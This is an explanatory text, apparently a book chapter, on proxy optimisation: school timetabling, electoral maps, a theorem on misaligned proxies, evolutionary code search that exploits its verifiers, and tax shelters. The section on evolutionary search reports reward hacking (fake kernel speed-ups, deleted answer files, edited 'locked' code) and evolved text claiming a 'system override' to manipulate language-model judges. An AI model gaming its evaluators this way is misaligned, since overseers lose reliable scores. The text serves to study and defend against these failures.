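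Stating the weight as an exchange rate is safer. In this example, people have to decide whether 15 minutes of extra sleep for teenagers is worth more than $1 million a year. They will disagree, but they can see what they are disagreeing about. However, there is still no exchange rate at which B would be the best option.

### Minimums and strict priorities

Setting a minimum score for each criterion does make it possible to choose B. If every timetable must score at least 3 on both criteria, only B qualifies. If the minimum is 5, no timetable qualifies, so whoever sets the minimum needs some idea of what scores are possible.

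A timetable scores no better for exceeding a minimum level of convenience, so an optimiser set to cut costs will let convenience fall to that minimum whenever doing so saves a bus. The minimum has to be a level that people would accept, because they will probably get it.

Wu proposed a limit of this kind, saying that no school's hours should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Her limit would have ruled out the Mendell's new hours but still let schools swap between neighbouring start times, which are about an hour apart. A district could have evaded it, though, by making the Mendell finish 135 minutes earlier in steps of 60, 60 and 15 minutes over three years.

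A *strict order of priority* chooses the best option on the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties. If sleep comes first, A wins. It would also beat a timetable that scored (9.99, 10), because it still scores higher on sleep. Finely measured quantities almost never tie, so the second criterion almost never counts. Later criteria count more often in Utah's ranking for electoral maps, because the number of divided counties is a small whole number and many maps tie on it. Whoever decides how precisely to measure the first criterion therefore decides whether the others matter.

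Treating small differences as ties can also make the rankings circular. Suppose gaps of up to one point on sleep count as ties, which convenience then breaks, and three timetables score (10, 0), (9.4, 5) and (8.8, 10) on sleep and convenience. The second beats the first on convenience, and so does the third against the second. But the first beats the third, because it is 1.2 points better on sleep. If a committee compares two timetables and then puts the winner against the remaining one, whoever chooses the order can make any of the three win.

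### When true value falls without limit

These methods can only balance criteria that somebody has listed. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens to the criteria left out.

In their model, a person values several *attributes* of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so eventually getting more of one means accepting less of another. The person gives an optimiser a proxy that includes some but not all of the attributes. The optimiser then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy until it reaches its maximum, or forever if it has none.

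The first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the optimiser could get a better score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. A small invented example shows when it isn't. Let x be savings on buses, which the proxy includes, and y be family convenience, which it omits. The shared resource requires x + y ≤ 0, and the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each extra unit of either attribute is worth less than the last. Optimising x alone goes down this table:

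| Savings x | Convenience y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The optimiser helps at first because savings were too low. After the second row, every increase in the proxy makes things worse.

The main theorem gives two conditions for this kind of collapse. First, for any level of true value, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes it bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When the first condition holds, then for any level of true value, however low, a low enough floor for the omitted attribute guarantees a result no better than that level. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the optimiser works.

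Both conditions matter in the example. If convenience can't drop below −1, the optimiser has to stop at the third row, where the true value is −3.1, which is worse than the best possible result but much better than the starting point. If the true value were x + y, it would be zero in every row, because each unit of savings would make up for a lost unit of convenience. The first condition would then fail, since someone could trade one attribute for the other forever without loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of a suitable kind are enough to satisfy the first condition.

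### Which remedies would have worked in Boston

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove three remedies, assuming that the first condition holds and that returns diminish smoothly.

One approach is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. They acknowledge that this is hard to do without a list of what was omitted. In Boston it would have been impossible even with a list, because changing a school's hours always disrupts someone. Wu's one-hour limit was a looser version of the same idea.

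Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy, or switch the optimiser off, at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because the optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before anyone could react. The only safe course would be to switch it off at once and get no benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't change any attribute more than it needs to for the gain it makes. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes that currently give the most true value for each unit of shared resource. Close to the present state, any efficient gain on that proxy raises true value. As the state changes, the person chooses the attributes again.

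The third remedy combines the other two. At each interval, the proxy contains only the attribute that currently gives the most value per unit of resource and the one that gives the least, while all the others stay fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. However, it requires someone who can always identify those two attributes, and anyone who knows that much has already solved most of the original problem.

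Boston meets some of the theorem's assumptions. The schools shared a limited fleet of buses, the published goals omitted something families cared about, and the search optimised the remaining goals aggressively. But the second condition holds only weakly. No school can start at three in the morning, so the damage to any family's day had a limit and the true value could not fall indefinitely, though it could fall far enough to make the plan unacceptable to thousands of parents. Ito and the protesters disagreed about whether the city as a whole would have been worse off.

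The efficiency assumption is also doubtful, because nothing in the scoring favoured keeping a school's existing hours. A rule that favoured existing hours whenever two timetables scored the same would not have worsened the score.

Boston's optimiser also produced a finished timetable instead of changing school start times step by step, so people could inspect it before it took effect. But when they disliked it, the district's only response was to stop using the optimiser, and teenagers kept starting school early.

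Delarue and Martin tried the interactive approach with Zhen Lian in San Francisco, where the school district had to comply with a state law requiring later start times. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, reports that they replaced the detailed bus model with a rougher one, which cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to less than one. District officials could select constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best timetables that met them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) says the tools covered thousands of near-optimal schedules and showed how each choice would affect costs, preferences and existing routines. Officials could now weigh disruption against the other goals.

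San Francisco adopted new times for all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. In a later survey, a majority of elementary school families and staff approved. *Surprise?*, a research summary, reports average satisfaction of 3.26 among families and 2.98 among African American respondents, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. Overall approval was mild, but the new times were received much better than Boston's. The interactive tools may deserve only part of the credit, because San Francisco also had a legal deadline, and its pupils were learning from home when officials chose the times, so families had less of a routine to disrupt.

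Even a complete list of attributes may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, for reinforcement learning, that a proxy can go badly wrong if it gives even a small reward to something useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy may stay at that step and never reach the goal. Cheaper buses are such a step, since Boston's officials intended to spend the savings in classrooms.

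### Drawing districts first and choosing the goal afterwards

Electoral mapmakers can also see what is possible before they commit to a goal. The program in *Fairmandering* (Gurnee and Shmoys, 2021) first draws many compact districts without using voting data, then selects a map from them according to whatever definition of fairness someone supplies.

The first step builds an enormous number of maps from a small number of districts. Suppose a state needs 16 districts. The program cuts it into halves, quarters and eighths, and then divides each eighth into two districts in 32 ways. Any of the 32 divisions of one eighth can be paired with any of the 32 for the other eighth in its quarter, so each quarter has 32 × 32, or about a thousand, plans. Each half has about a million, and the whole state has about a trillion, all made from only 512 districts.

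Those trillion maps would all share the same first few cuts, so they would look much alike. Gurnee and Shmoys therefore start again with hundreds or thousands of different first cuts and make only a few divisions at each later stage. Every cut must produce regions that have the right population and are each in one piece, and the program makes them as compact as it can.

For the second step, each district j gets a number c: the share of seats a party ought to win, minus its chance of winning that district. The program then solves:

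```
minimise | c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + … |
```

Each x is 1 if the district is on the map and 0 if not, and the chosen districts must cover every part of the state exactly once. For a party with 46 percent of the vote, the fair share might be 46 percent of seats if the goal is proportionality, or 42 percent if the goal is an efficiency gap of zero. Changing the goal changes only the values of c, so the program can reuse the same districts. A mapmaker can also set minimums at this stage, such as a minimum number of competitive districts.

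This avoids one weakness of a weighted sum, which can select a compromise between compactness and fairness only if that compromise scores best on some weighted combination of the two. Here, compactness restricts the stock and fairness decides the selection from it. Gurnee and Shmoys defend this approach with evidence that the two are almost unrelated. Across 38 states, the average correlation between a map's compactness and the size of its efficiency gap was between 0 and 0.11, depending on the measure of compactness. But in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Georgia, more compact maps tended to be less fair, because they packed Democrats into big-city districts.

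Gurnee and Shmoys found that choosing among these compact districts alone could move the Democrats' expected share of the U.S. House of Representatives from 43 to 62 percent. Only 15 states had a map on which expected seats matched expected votes, and only half of the states with more than one district had a map with an expected efficiency gap of zero. A legislature that learned this before writing its law could avoid setting a requirement that no map in its state can meet.

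The program can just as easily select the map that gives one party the most seats. Even with an honest goal, a state that has one fair map usually has many, and Gurnee and Shmoys suggest choosing among them on other grounds, such as competitiveness or keeping communities together. A mapmaker could use that freedom to protect friendly incumbents, since all of these maps would score equally well on fairness.

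It also matters who sees the possibilities before the goal is fixed. San Francisco's officials could try out priorities freely because they had little to gain from any particular timetable. A political party with the same freedom could choose whichever definition of fairness won it the most seats, just as legislators could with definitions of compactness. Making a legislature fix its definition first would prevent this, but the legislature would then have to choose without knowing which definitions its state could satisfy. An independent commission could explore the options for the legislature, if its members had no stake in who won.

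## Evolutionary search that exploits its own scoring code

A program that draws electoral maps or plans school timetables can exploit a badly chosen score, but it can't affect how the score is calculated, because its output is only data, such as a list of precincts and their districts. Some newer systems search for computer programs instead, and they have to run each candidate to score it. A candidate can then exploit faults in the scoring code, such as rounding errors or a missing check, and may even change the code if nothing protects it.

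AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes both its successes and its exploits of the scoring code. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on it in several.

### How AlphaEvolve works

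The user supplies a few simple programs and a *verifier*, the program that checks and scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

1. A large language model receives some of the better programs found so far and writes edited versions of them.
2. The verifier runs each new version and gives it a score.
3. The higher-scoring versions join the pool that supplies the language model's next examples.

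In the mode the researchers used most, each candidate program runs its own search, with a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of objects. This makes the system more powerful, but also more likely to find a rare fault in the verifier.

The loop resembles hill climbing on electoral maps, with a language model proposing the changes. Only the pool of programs changes and the model stays the same, so the loop isn't reinforcement learning, even if the model's developers used reinforcement learning to train it.

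### A score better than the true optimum

One of the 67 problems concerned graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs. A graph's edge density is the share of possible edges it contains, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles. The problem was to find the lowest possible triangle density of a very large graph at each edge density. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, so the researchers could compare AlphaEvolve's results with it.

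Each candidate program had to supply 100 graphs. The verifier plotted them by edge density and triangle density, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better. Georgiev and colleagues realised their mistake when the area fell below that under Razborov's curve, which no real set of graphs could achieve.

Razborov's curve contains arcs that bulge upwards. A straight line between two points on the same arc passes below the arc, so the verifier was giving credit for graphs that can't exist. The search had spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

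For example, splitting a graph's points into two equal groups and joining every pair from different groups gives an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, Razborov's formula gives a minimum triangle density of 0.142, but a straight line between these two graphs gives 0.133.

To repair the verifier, the researchers used two facts about the true curve. It never falls as edge density rises, and its slope is never more than 3. Each graph therefore sets an upper limit on the curve everywhere else: a horizontal line to the left of its point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The new score was the area under the lowest of these limits. Between the two graphs above, the methods compare as follows:

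| Method | Triangle density at edge density 0.6 | Area between the two graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (original verifier) | 0.133 | 0.0185 |
| True minimum | 0.142 | 0.0194 |
| Upper limits (repaired verifier) | 0.222 | 0.0288 |

The repaired verifier overestimates the area, so its errors can only worsen the search's score. The search can improve its score only by supplying real graphs that fill the gap. After the repair, it converged on the correct curve.

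The researchers had told the language model to find 100 lists of numbers without explaining what problem the lists were for. The model had no obvious way to tell an invalid improvement from a real one, so this exploit is poor evidence that it intended to cheat.

### Spikes, tolerances and degenerate shapes

The researchers first tried to find how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total area. They let the language model suggest any function, and the verifier estimated the areas numerically. In every attempt, the search eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

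Suppose, for example, that a verifier estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by measuring its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then joining the heights with straight lines. A function that equals 1 within 0.0005 of each of those points, and 0 everywhere else, has an estimated area of 1 but a true area of 0.01.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. This had worked on similar problems. A step function can't contain a spike that goes undetected between two measurements, and a program can calculate its overlaps by adding up products. The overlap changes linearly as the shift increases from one multiple of the step width to the next, so the verifier has to check only a limited number of shifts. The restriction excludes smoother functions, but a function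 with many steps can approximate them, and the researchers used 50,000 steps on a related problem.

Other problems require two quantities to be exactly equal, but computers usually store rounded numbers, so the verifier must accept a small error. In the kissing number problem, for instance, the aim is to make as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one without overlapping. The researchers added up all the overlaps and accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰. Even an overlap that small could have meant that there was no room for the last sphere, so they then proved that an exact arrangement existed close to the approximate one. In 11 dimensions, this raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

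A tolerance also allows *degenerate* solutions, which nearly meet a condition by collapsing the shape that was supposed to meet it. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. A program could nearly satisfy this by crowding vertices together, since points in almost the same place are almost the same distance from any other point. To prevent this, the researchers divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so making that side ten times shorter multiplies the penalty for the same error by 100. The search found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

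When the task was to make seven infinitely long cylinders touch one another, the search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel. To prevent this, the verifier required every contact to fall inside a cube with sides of length 100.

Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers, but it is slow. On one problem, the researchers compared a fast, "leaky" verifier that rounded with a slower one that used fractions. A sensible compromise is to use the fast verifier during the search and the exact one on the winners. However, the search may spend most of its time exploiting errors in the fast verifier, so that none of the winners passes the exact check.

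Some of the paper's results still lack exact verification. The search found new sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere, to within 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues suggest using software that can certify an exact solution nearby, but leave this to future work.

### When another language model keeps the score

The researchers also built games in which the score depended on a second language model. In one of them, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units of currency for a correct answer, and paid 1 unit to see the function's value at a point or 10 to ask an "oracle" a question. The oracle was a cheap language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it.

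The search found wordings that got the oracle to reveal the function. When asked whether the function was periodic, the oracle might begin by identifying it as 1/(x+6). The best programs ended up competing on how quickly they got it to do this. The researchers then limited its replies to "yes" and "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the oracle from revealing the function, but the cheap model used as the oracle often gave wrong answers, especially to harder questions.

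An unreliable scorer can also penalise a correct solution. In a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, one guard always tells the truth, another always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind one particular door. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door, and the best prize is $110. Within minutes the search found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. The strategy averaged $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards misinterpreted its convoluted questions.

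Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then produced manipulative messages. The final one claimed that a system override had suspended the guards' roles and that the guards must tell the truth, and it earned the full $110. The search had already solved the puzzle as intended, so any further gains had to come from exploiting the guards' weaknesses.

### Programs that passed their tests

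Evolutionary search exploited scoring code long before language models could write programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of such cases. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, rewarding those that moved fastest along the ground. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. To prevent this, he had to let the creatures settle before scoring began.

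The collection also describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes until the software passes a set of tests. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Another experiment compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, stored in separate files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score because of how the scoring code handled missing files.

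These failures are easy to recognise, but wrong patches in larger programs can go unnoticed for years. GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in real software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

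The difference had two causes. First, some of the test scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error, not whether its output was right. When Qi and colleagues checked the output too, GenProg had patches that passed every test for just 18 bugs. Second, the tests didn't cover everything the program's features were meant to do. Most of the remaining patches were still wrong, often because they removed the feature that contained the bug, and the tests didn't detect the loss. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

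Better scripts could fix the first fault, which was in the scoring code, but running the tests more carefully would not have fixed the second, because the problem was which tests had been chosen.

### The CUDA Engineer's false speed-ups

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Sakana claimed its kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

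Programmers outside the company tested the kernels and soon found that some of the claims were false. One kernel advertised as about 150 times faster than the original was actually slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct results. The company said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

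A memory exploit of this kind can be very simple. The evaluator might compute the right answer with trusted code and then release the memory that held it. If a kernel receives the same block of memory for its output, it can return the right answer without calculating anything and appear extremely fast.

Sakana's researchers later examined the problem more systematically. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a way to specify what a kernel must do, reports that Sakana's follow-up work demonstrated kernels that passed the checks in a widely used benchmark with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels contained ready-made outputs for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the numbers they would receive. *Kernel Contracts* attributes this to the benchmark testing only a few input sizes, even though a kernel is implicitly supposed to work on every size it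 accepts.

### How often search exploits its evaluator

Recent measurements vary widely. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written by coding agents, flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
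| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer didn't record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving the answer during the correctness check and reusing it during the timing | 67 | 1.6% |

By contrast, *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an audit of 90 evolutionary runs in which no candidate tried to read the verifier or its hidden test cases. Some had an obvious opportunity to do so, because 120 of 131 failed evaluations returned an error message that included the verifier's location on the computer.

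Two of the 90 runs did use error messages for another purpose, though neither revealed any hidden data. In one, a candidate tested about 150 packing rules on data it had generated itself, then put their ranking in an error message so that the language model could read it. Both runs belonged to a group labelled "No-analysis", so the candidates were apparently restoring an ability that the researchers had removed.

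These figures don't support a single general rate. The kernel benchmark counted submissions, while the audit counted runs, each of which contains many candidates. The tasks and models differed, and the kernels came from coding agents that may not have used evolutionary search. The 14.5 percent figure includes only exploits that the benchmark's checks detected.

Even a rare exploit can matter, because the search keeps whatever scores best. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for rules that reduce a language model's memory use. As the model processes a text, it stores data about earlier parts, and the rule chooses which entries to keep. One evolved program ranked the entries but left out the step that discards the less important ones, so it kept them all. The verifier accepted the program because it never checked the number of entries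 kept against the limit.

In another run, the search made a similar change to code that the file's comments marked as locked. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one instead. They acknowledge that a single run can't show whether the earlier program was more than a lucky find.

*Vulcan* (2025) describes evolved rules for managing a computer's cache that appeared to be 3 to 5.1 percent better than discarding the oldest item first. Part of the gain came from under-reporting how much extra memory the rules used. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) warns that the advantages of such agents depend heavily on how the evaluator is specified. A final score is therefore weak evidence of progress unless people can also inspect the evaluator.

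### Keeping candidates away from the verifier

The simplest defence is to put the scoring code where candidates can't change it. *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which applies program search to particle physics, runs a fixed verifier outside the area that the coding agent can edit. The same separation would have protected GenProg's files of correct answers. Marking code as locked in a comment doesn't protect it, as the memory experiment showed.

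Isolation doesn't help when the verifier checks the wrong thing. AlphaEvolve's triangle exploit needed no access to the scoring code, because the candidates returned valid numbers that the verifier misinterpreted. The fix in that case was conservative scoring, which gives credit only for what the verifier can prove.

Conservative scoring usually understates what the search has found. For example, the researchers looked for the largest three-dimensional "sofa" that could pass through a corridor with two turns. Their verifier divided the sofa into tiny cells and counted only those certain to stay inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, but they estimated the true volume at 1.84. The two earlier designs had volumes of about 1.74 and 1.77, so the new sofa was larger even by the conservative figure. Had the margin been smaller, conservative scoring could have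 hidden a real improvement.

Hidden tests are useful when a verifier can check only some of the cases that matter. In one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve had to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one uncovered square in each row and column. The prompt specified a method that worked for every grid size, but the verifier tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36 by 36. One evolved program was optimal on those sizes but unreliable on others. A few hidden tests with other sizes would have revealed this.

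However, hidden tests are weaker against a search than against a single program. Suppose a faulty program fails on 1 percent of inputs. It has an 82 percent chance of passing 20 random tests, and it takes 459 tests to reduce that chance to 1 percent. If the search produces 1,000 different programs that each fail on 1 percent of inputs, about ten of them will still pass all 459 tests. The verifier can draw new tests each time, but if it keeps returning the results to the search, the search will gradually adapt to the kind of test it uses.

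Another option is to have a person or a model read the winning code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) introduces Vesper, a system in which a second coding agent reads each successful candidate and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper doesn't let the search build on flagged candidates, because an exploit with a very high score would otherwise be copied into many later programs.

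But the reviewing agent then becomes part of what the search has to satisfy, so only the exploits that the agent misses survive. AlphaEvolve's success with the guards also suggests that evolved text could persuade a reviewing model to approve a bad program. Vesper's check is worth adding to a strict verifier, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

### Surprising scores and human review

People often find exploits by noticing that a score is too good. This worked for the triangle problem because Razborov had proved the best possible result. On an open problem, nobody knows the limit, so a surprisingly good score might be a real discovery.

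An unexpectedly good score can be correct. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which values satisfied an inequality about polynomials, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results contradicted them. When they studied the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities. A verifier that automatically rejected such scores could have discarded this result.

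A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof, because testing can cover only some of them. In a finite version of three-dimensional space, AlphaEvolve found small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The verifier could test the construction on many prime numbers but not all. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof that the construction worked in general, and a third system, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

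Even an exact verifier can reward solutions that don't answer the intended question. On a problem about how certain sets of numbers grow, AlphaEvolve found examples that slightly beat the expected growth rate, and the verifier scored them correctly. But the problem concerned what happens as the sets become extremely large. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small sizes they had tested and would become negligible at larger ones.

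### When no exact check exists

The solution to many of the 67 problems is an object that a program can check completely. A kernel is harder to check because its speed depends on the machine that runs it. It also has to work on far more inputs than anyone can test, so passing the tests doesn't prove that it is correct.

It may not be clear what counts as the right answer. Two correct kernels can give slightly different results because they round in different places, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance. The most common exploit in *SOL-ExecBench* was to calculate faster by using less precise numbers while staying within that tolerance. Some users might be happy with such a kernel, but others might run it thousands of times in a row and find that the errors build up. The same tolerance applies to both uses, so someone has to state the required precision as a separate rule.

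The benchmarks' designers have responded by checking how a kernel gets its result as well as the result itself. *CANN Bench* (2026) awards credit for speed only if it can validate the output and confirm that the submitted kernel did the measured work. *Kernel Contracts* proposes also testing input sizes that the search hasn't seen, but says this won't eliminate exploits.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by putting each kernel inside a complete AI application. Two separate programs, which the kernel can't access, measure the application's response time and the accuracy of its answers. If a kernel moves its work somewhere that an ordinary timer doesn't record, the application either has to wait for the result or gives wrong answers. Testing a whole application presumably takes longer than testing a single kernel, so a search with the same amount of computing can try fewer candidates.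 The kernel is also tested only on the inputs that this application produces, so it could still fail in another one.

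## Tax shelters and the economic substance standard

A tax shelter is a series of transactions that follows each tax rule correctly but produces a saving the legislature never intended. The advisers who design shelters are optimisers who minimise the tax bill within the wording of the tax code. When a government closes one shelter, advisers often adapt it. For example, American auditors changed their checks to catch a scheme called BOSS, but the new checks missed a variant known as Son of BOSS.

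American law has two defences against tax shelters. Congress and the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), can write a rule against each scheme they discover. Courts can also apply a standard afterwards and disallow a tax benefit if the transactions behind it had no real purpose except to save tax.

### Three sensible rules and a hotel

A scheme called iBOB, short for Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis, shows how correct steps can add up to a tax shelter. Mr Jones controls JonesCo, a partnership that owns 99 percent of a second partnership, NewCo, which owns a hotel. JonesCo's share of the hotel is worth $198. The share's *basis*, the figure from which the law measures a gain, is roughly what the owner paid, here $119. Partnerships pay no income tax, so if NewCo sells the hotel, the $79 gain passes through to Jones.

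Jones first has FamilyTrust, which he also controls, buy JonesCo's share of NewCo. The trust pays with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. An election under section 754 of the tax code then raises the trust's share of the hotel's basis to the $198 purchase price. Finally, NewCo sells the hotel to a stranger for $200.

| | NewCo simply sells the hotel | FamilyTrust buys the share first |
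|---|---|---|
| Share of the sale price | $198 | $198 |
| Basis of that share | $119 | $198 |
| Gain taxed on the sale | $79 | $0 |

Raising the basis protects a buyer from paying tax on a gain that arose before the purchase, since the seller should pay it. Taxing a promissory note only when the money arrives protects a seller who has no cash yet. Passing gains through to the partners avoids taxing those gains twice. But Jones is on both sides of the sale. The buyer owes no tax on the earlier gain because the seller is supposed to pay it, and the seller owes nothing until the buyer pays the note, which never happens.

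### Schemes and auditors that evolve together

In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) tested whether a program could find iBOB by itself. Their system, STEALTH (Simulating Tax Evasion And Law Through Heuristics), came from an MIT project that the MITRE Corporation funded from 2012 to 2015, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Some of these researchers had already applied evolutionary search to partnership shelters in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014).

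STEALTH represents taxpayers and partnerships as points in a network, each with a portfolio of assets. In a transaction, two of them exchange one asset for another. The program checks whether the law allows the exchange, updates the basis of each asset and calculates any tax.

The program stores each scheme as a list of whole numbers, and a grammar translates the list into transactions. Suppose the program must next choose which of five parties gives up an asset: Brown, NewCo, Jones, JonesCo or FamilyTrust. It divides the next number in the list by five and uses the remainder to pick a party, counting from zero. The number 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects NewCo. Changing one number can therefore change a party, an asset or a price.

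The auditors are score sheets. Each sheet divides one point among several kinds of suspicious event, such as a sale between two linked parties. A scheme's audit score s is the sum of the points for every suspicious event in it, and the researchers treat this as its chance of an audit. If d is the tax loss that the scheme creates, the two sides have opposite objectives:

```
scheme's fitness  =   d × (1 − s)
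auditor's fitness = − d × (1 − s)
```

A scheme that creates a loss of $100 and has an audit score of 0.25 gets 75, and the score sheet gets −75. The program keeps and alters the fitter members of each population, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs, but here each side's success depends on what the other is doing. Hemberg and colleagues used 100 schemes and 100 score sheets, tested each against half of the other population, and ran the process for 100 generations. They repeated this 100 times under each of three sets of audit rules:

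- **No check for iBOB.** The sheets could give points only to three other suspicious patterns. Schemes using those patterns spread first, and the sheets adapted to catch them. Once iBOB appeared, it took over because no sheet could detect it. This happened in 34 percent of runs, and the researchers expected a higher figure with more generations.
- **A check for every known scheme.** The sheets started with a quarter of a point on each of four patterns, including iBOB. They caught everything from the start, and no scheme prospered.
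- **Too few resources for every check.** Each sheet had to give zero points to one of the four patterns. Schemes moved to whichever pattern most auditors were ignoring, the auditors slowly followed, and the schemes moved again.

The third experiment is the most realistic because it limits auditors' resources, and no tax authority can check everything. New schemes spread quickly, and auditors were slower to respond. However, Hemberg and colleagues added the limit to produce this cycle, so the experiment shows that such a cycle is possible, but not how often real ones occur.

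The researchers also put two more partnerships between NewCo and the hotel. STEALTH found the version of iBOB in which the trust buys a share of the partnership that directly owns the hotel. A purchase higher up the chain looks similar but saves no tax, and STEALTH never found one.

These successes depended on a grammar that supplied the parties, the assets and a few possible prices, and on a highly simplified model of the law. More importantly, the auditors could only move points among patterns that somebody had already listed. In the second experiment they could detect iBOB because the researchers knew about it. A later MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Bhattacharya), added language processing but also concentrated on iBOB.

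### Language models as tax advisers

Translating the tax code into a simulation is slow, so other researchers have tried language models that can read the law directly. In an article called "Shelter Check", Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed using AI to find tax shelters before taxpayers do. They then built a test set with the same name, which they describe in their 2025 paper *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* The test set contains 36 real American tax strategies, 29 of which come from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. Each strategy took a tax lawyer at least nine hours to reconstruct.

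For every strategy, the set contains the relevant law, the background facts, the taxpayer's goals, the steps and a legal analysis. It also contains a sabotaged step that definitely stops the strategy from working. The researchers asked four models whether it was at least "viable" that each strategy met its goals, meaning that the taxpayer had a reasonable legal basis for it. A perfect model would accept all 36 real strategies and none of the sabotaged ones:

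| Model | Real strategies accepted | Sabotaged strategies accepted | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 78% |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 57% |

The models far too often accepted strategies that don't work. If a tax agency generated many candidate strategies and only one in a hundred worked, o3's error rate would give it about 33 false alarms for every working strategy. The table may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged steps to remove loopholes that the models repeatedly claimed to find, until o3, Gemini and Claude no longer judged any of those strategies fully correct under the law.

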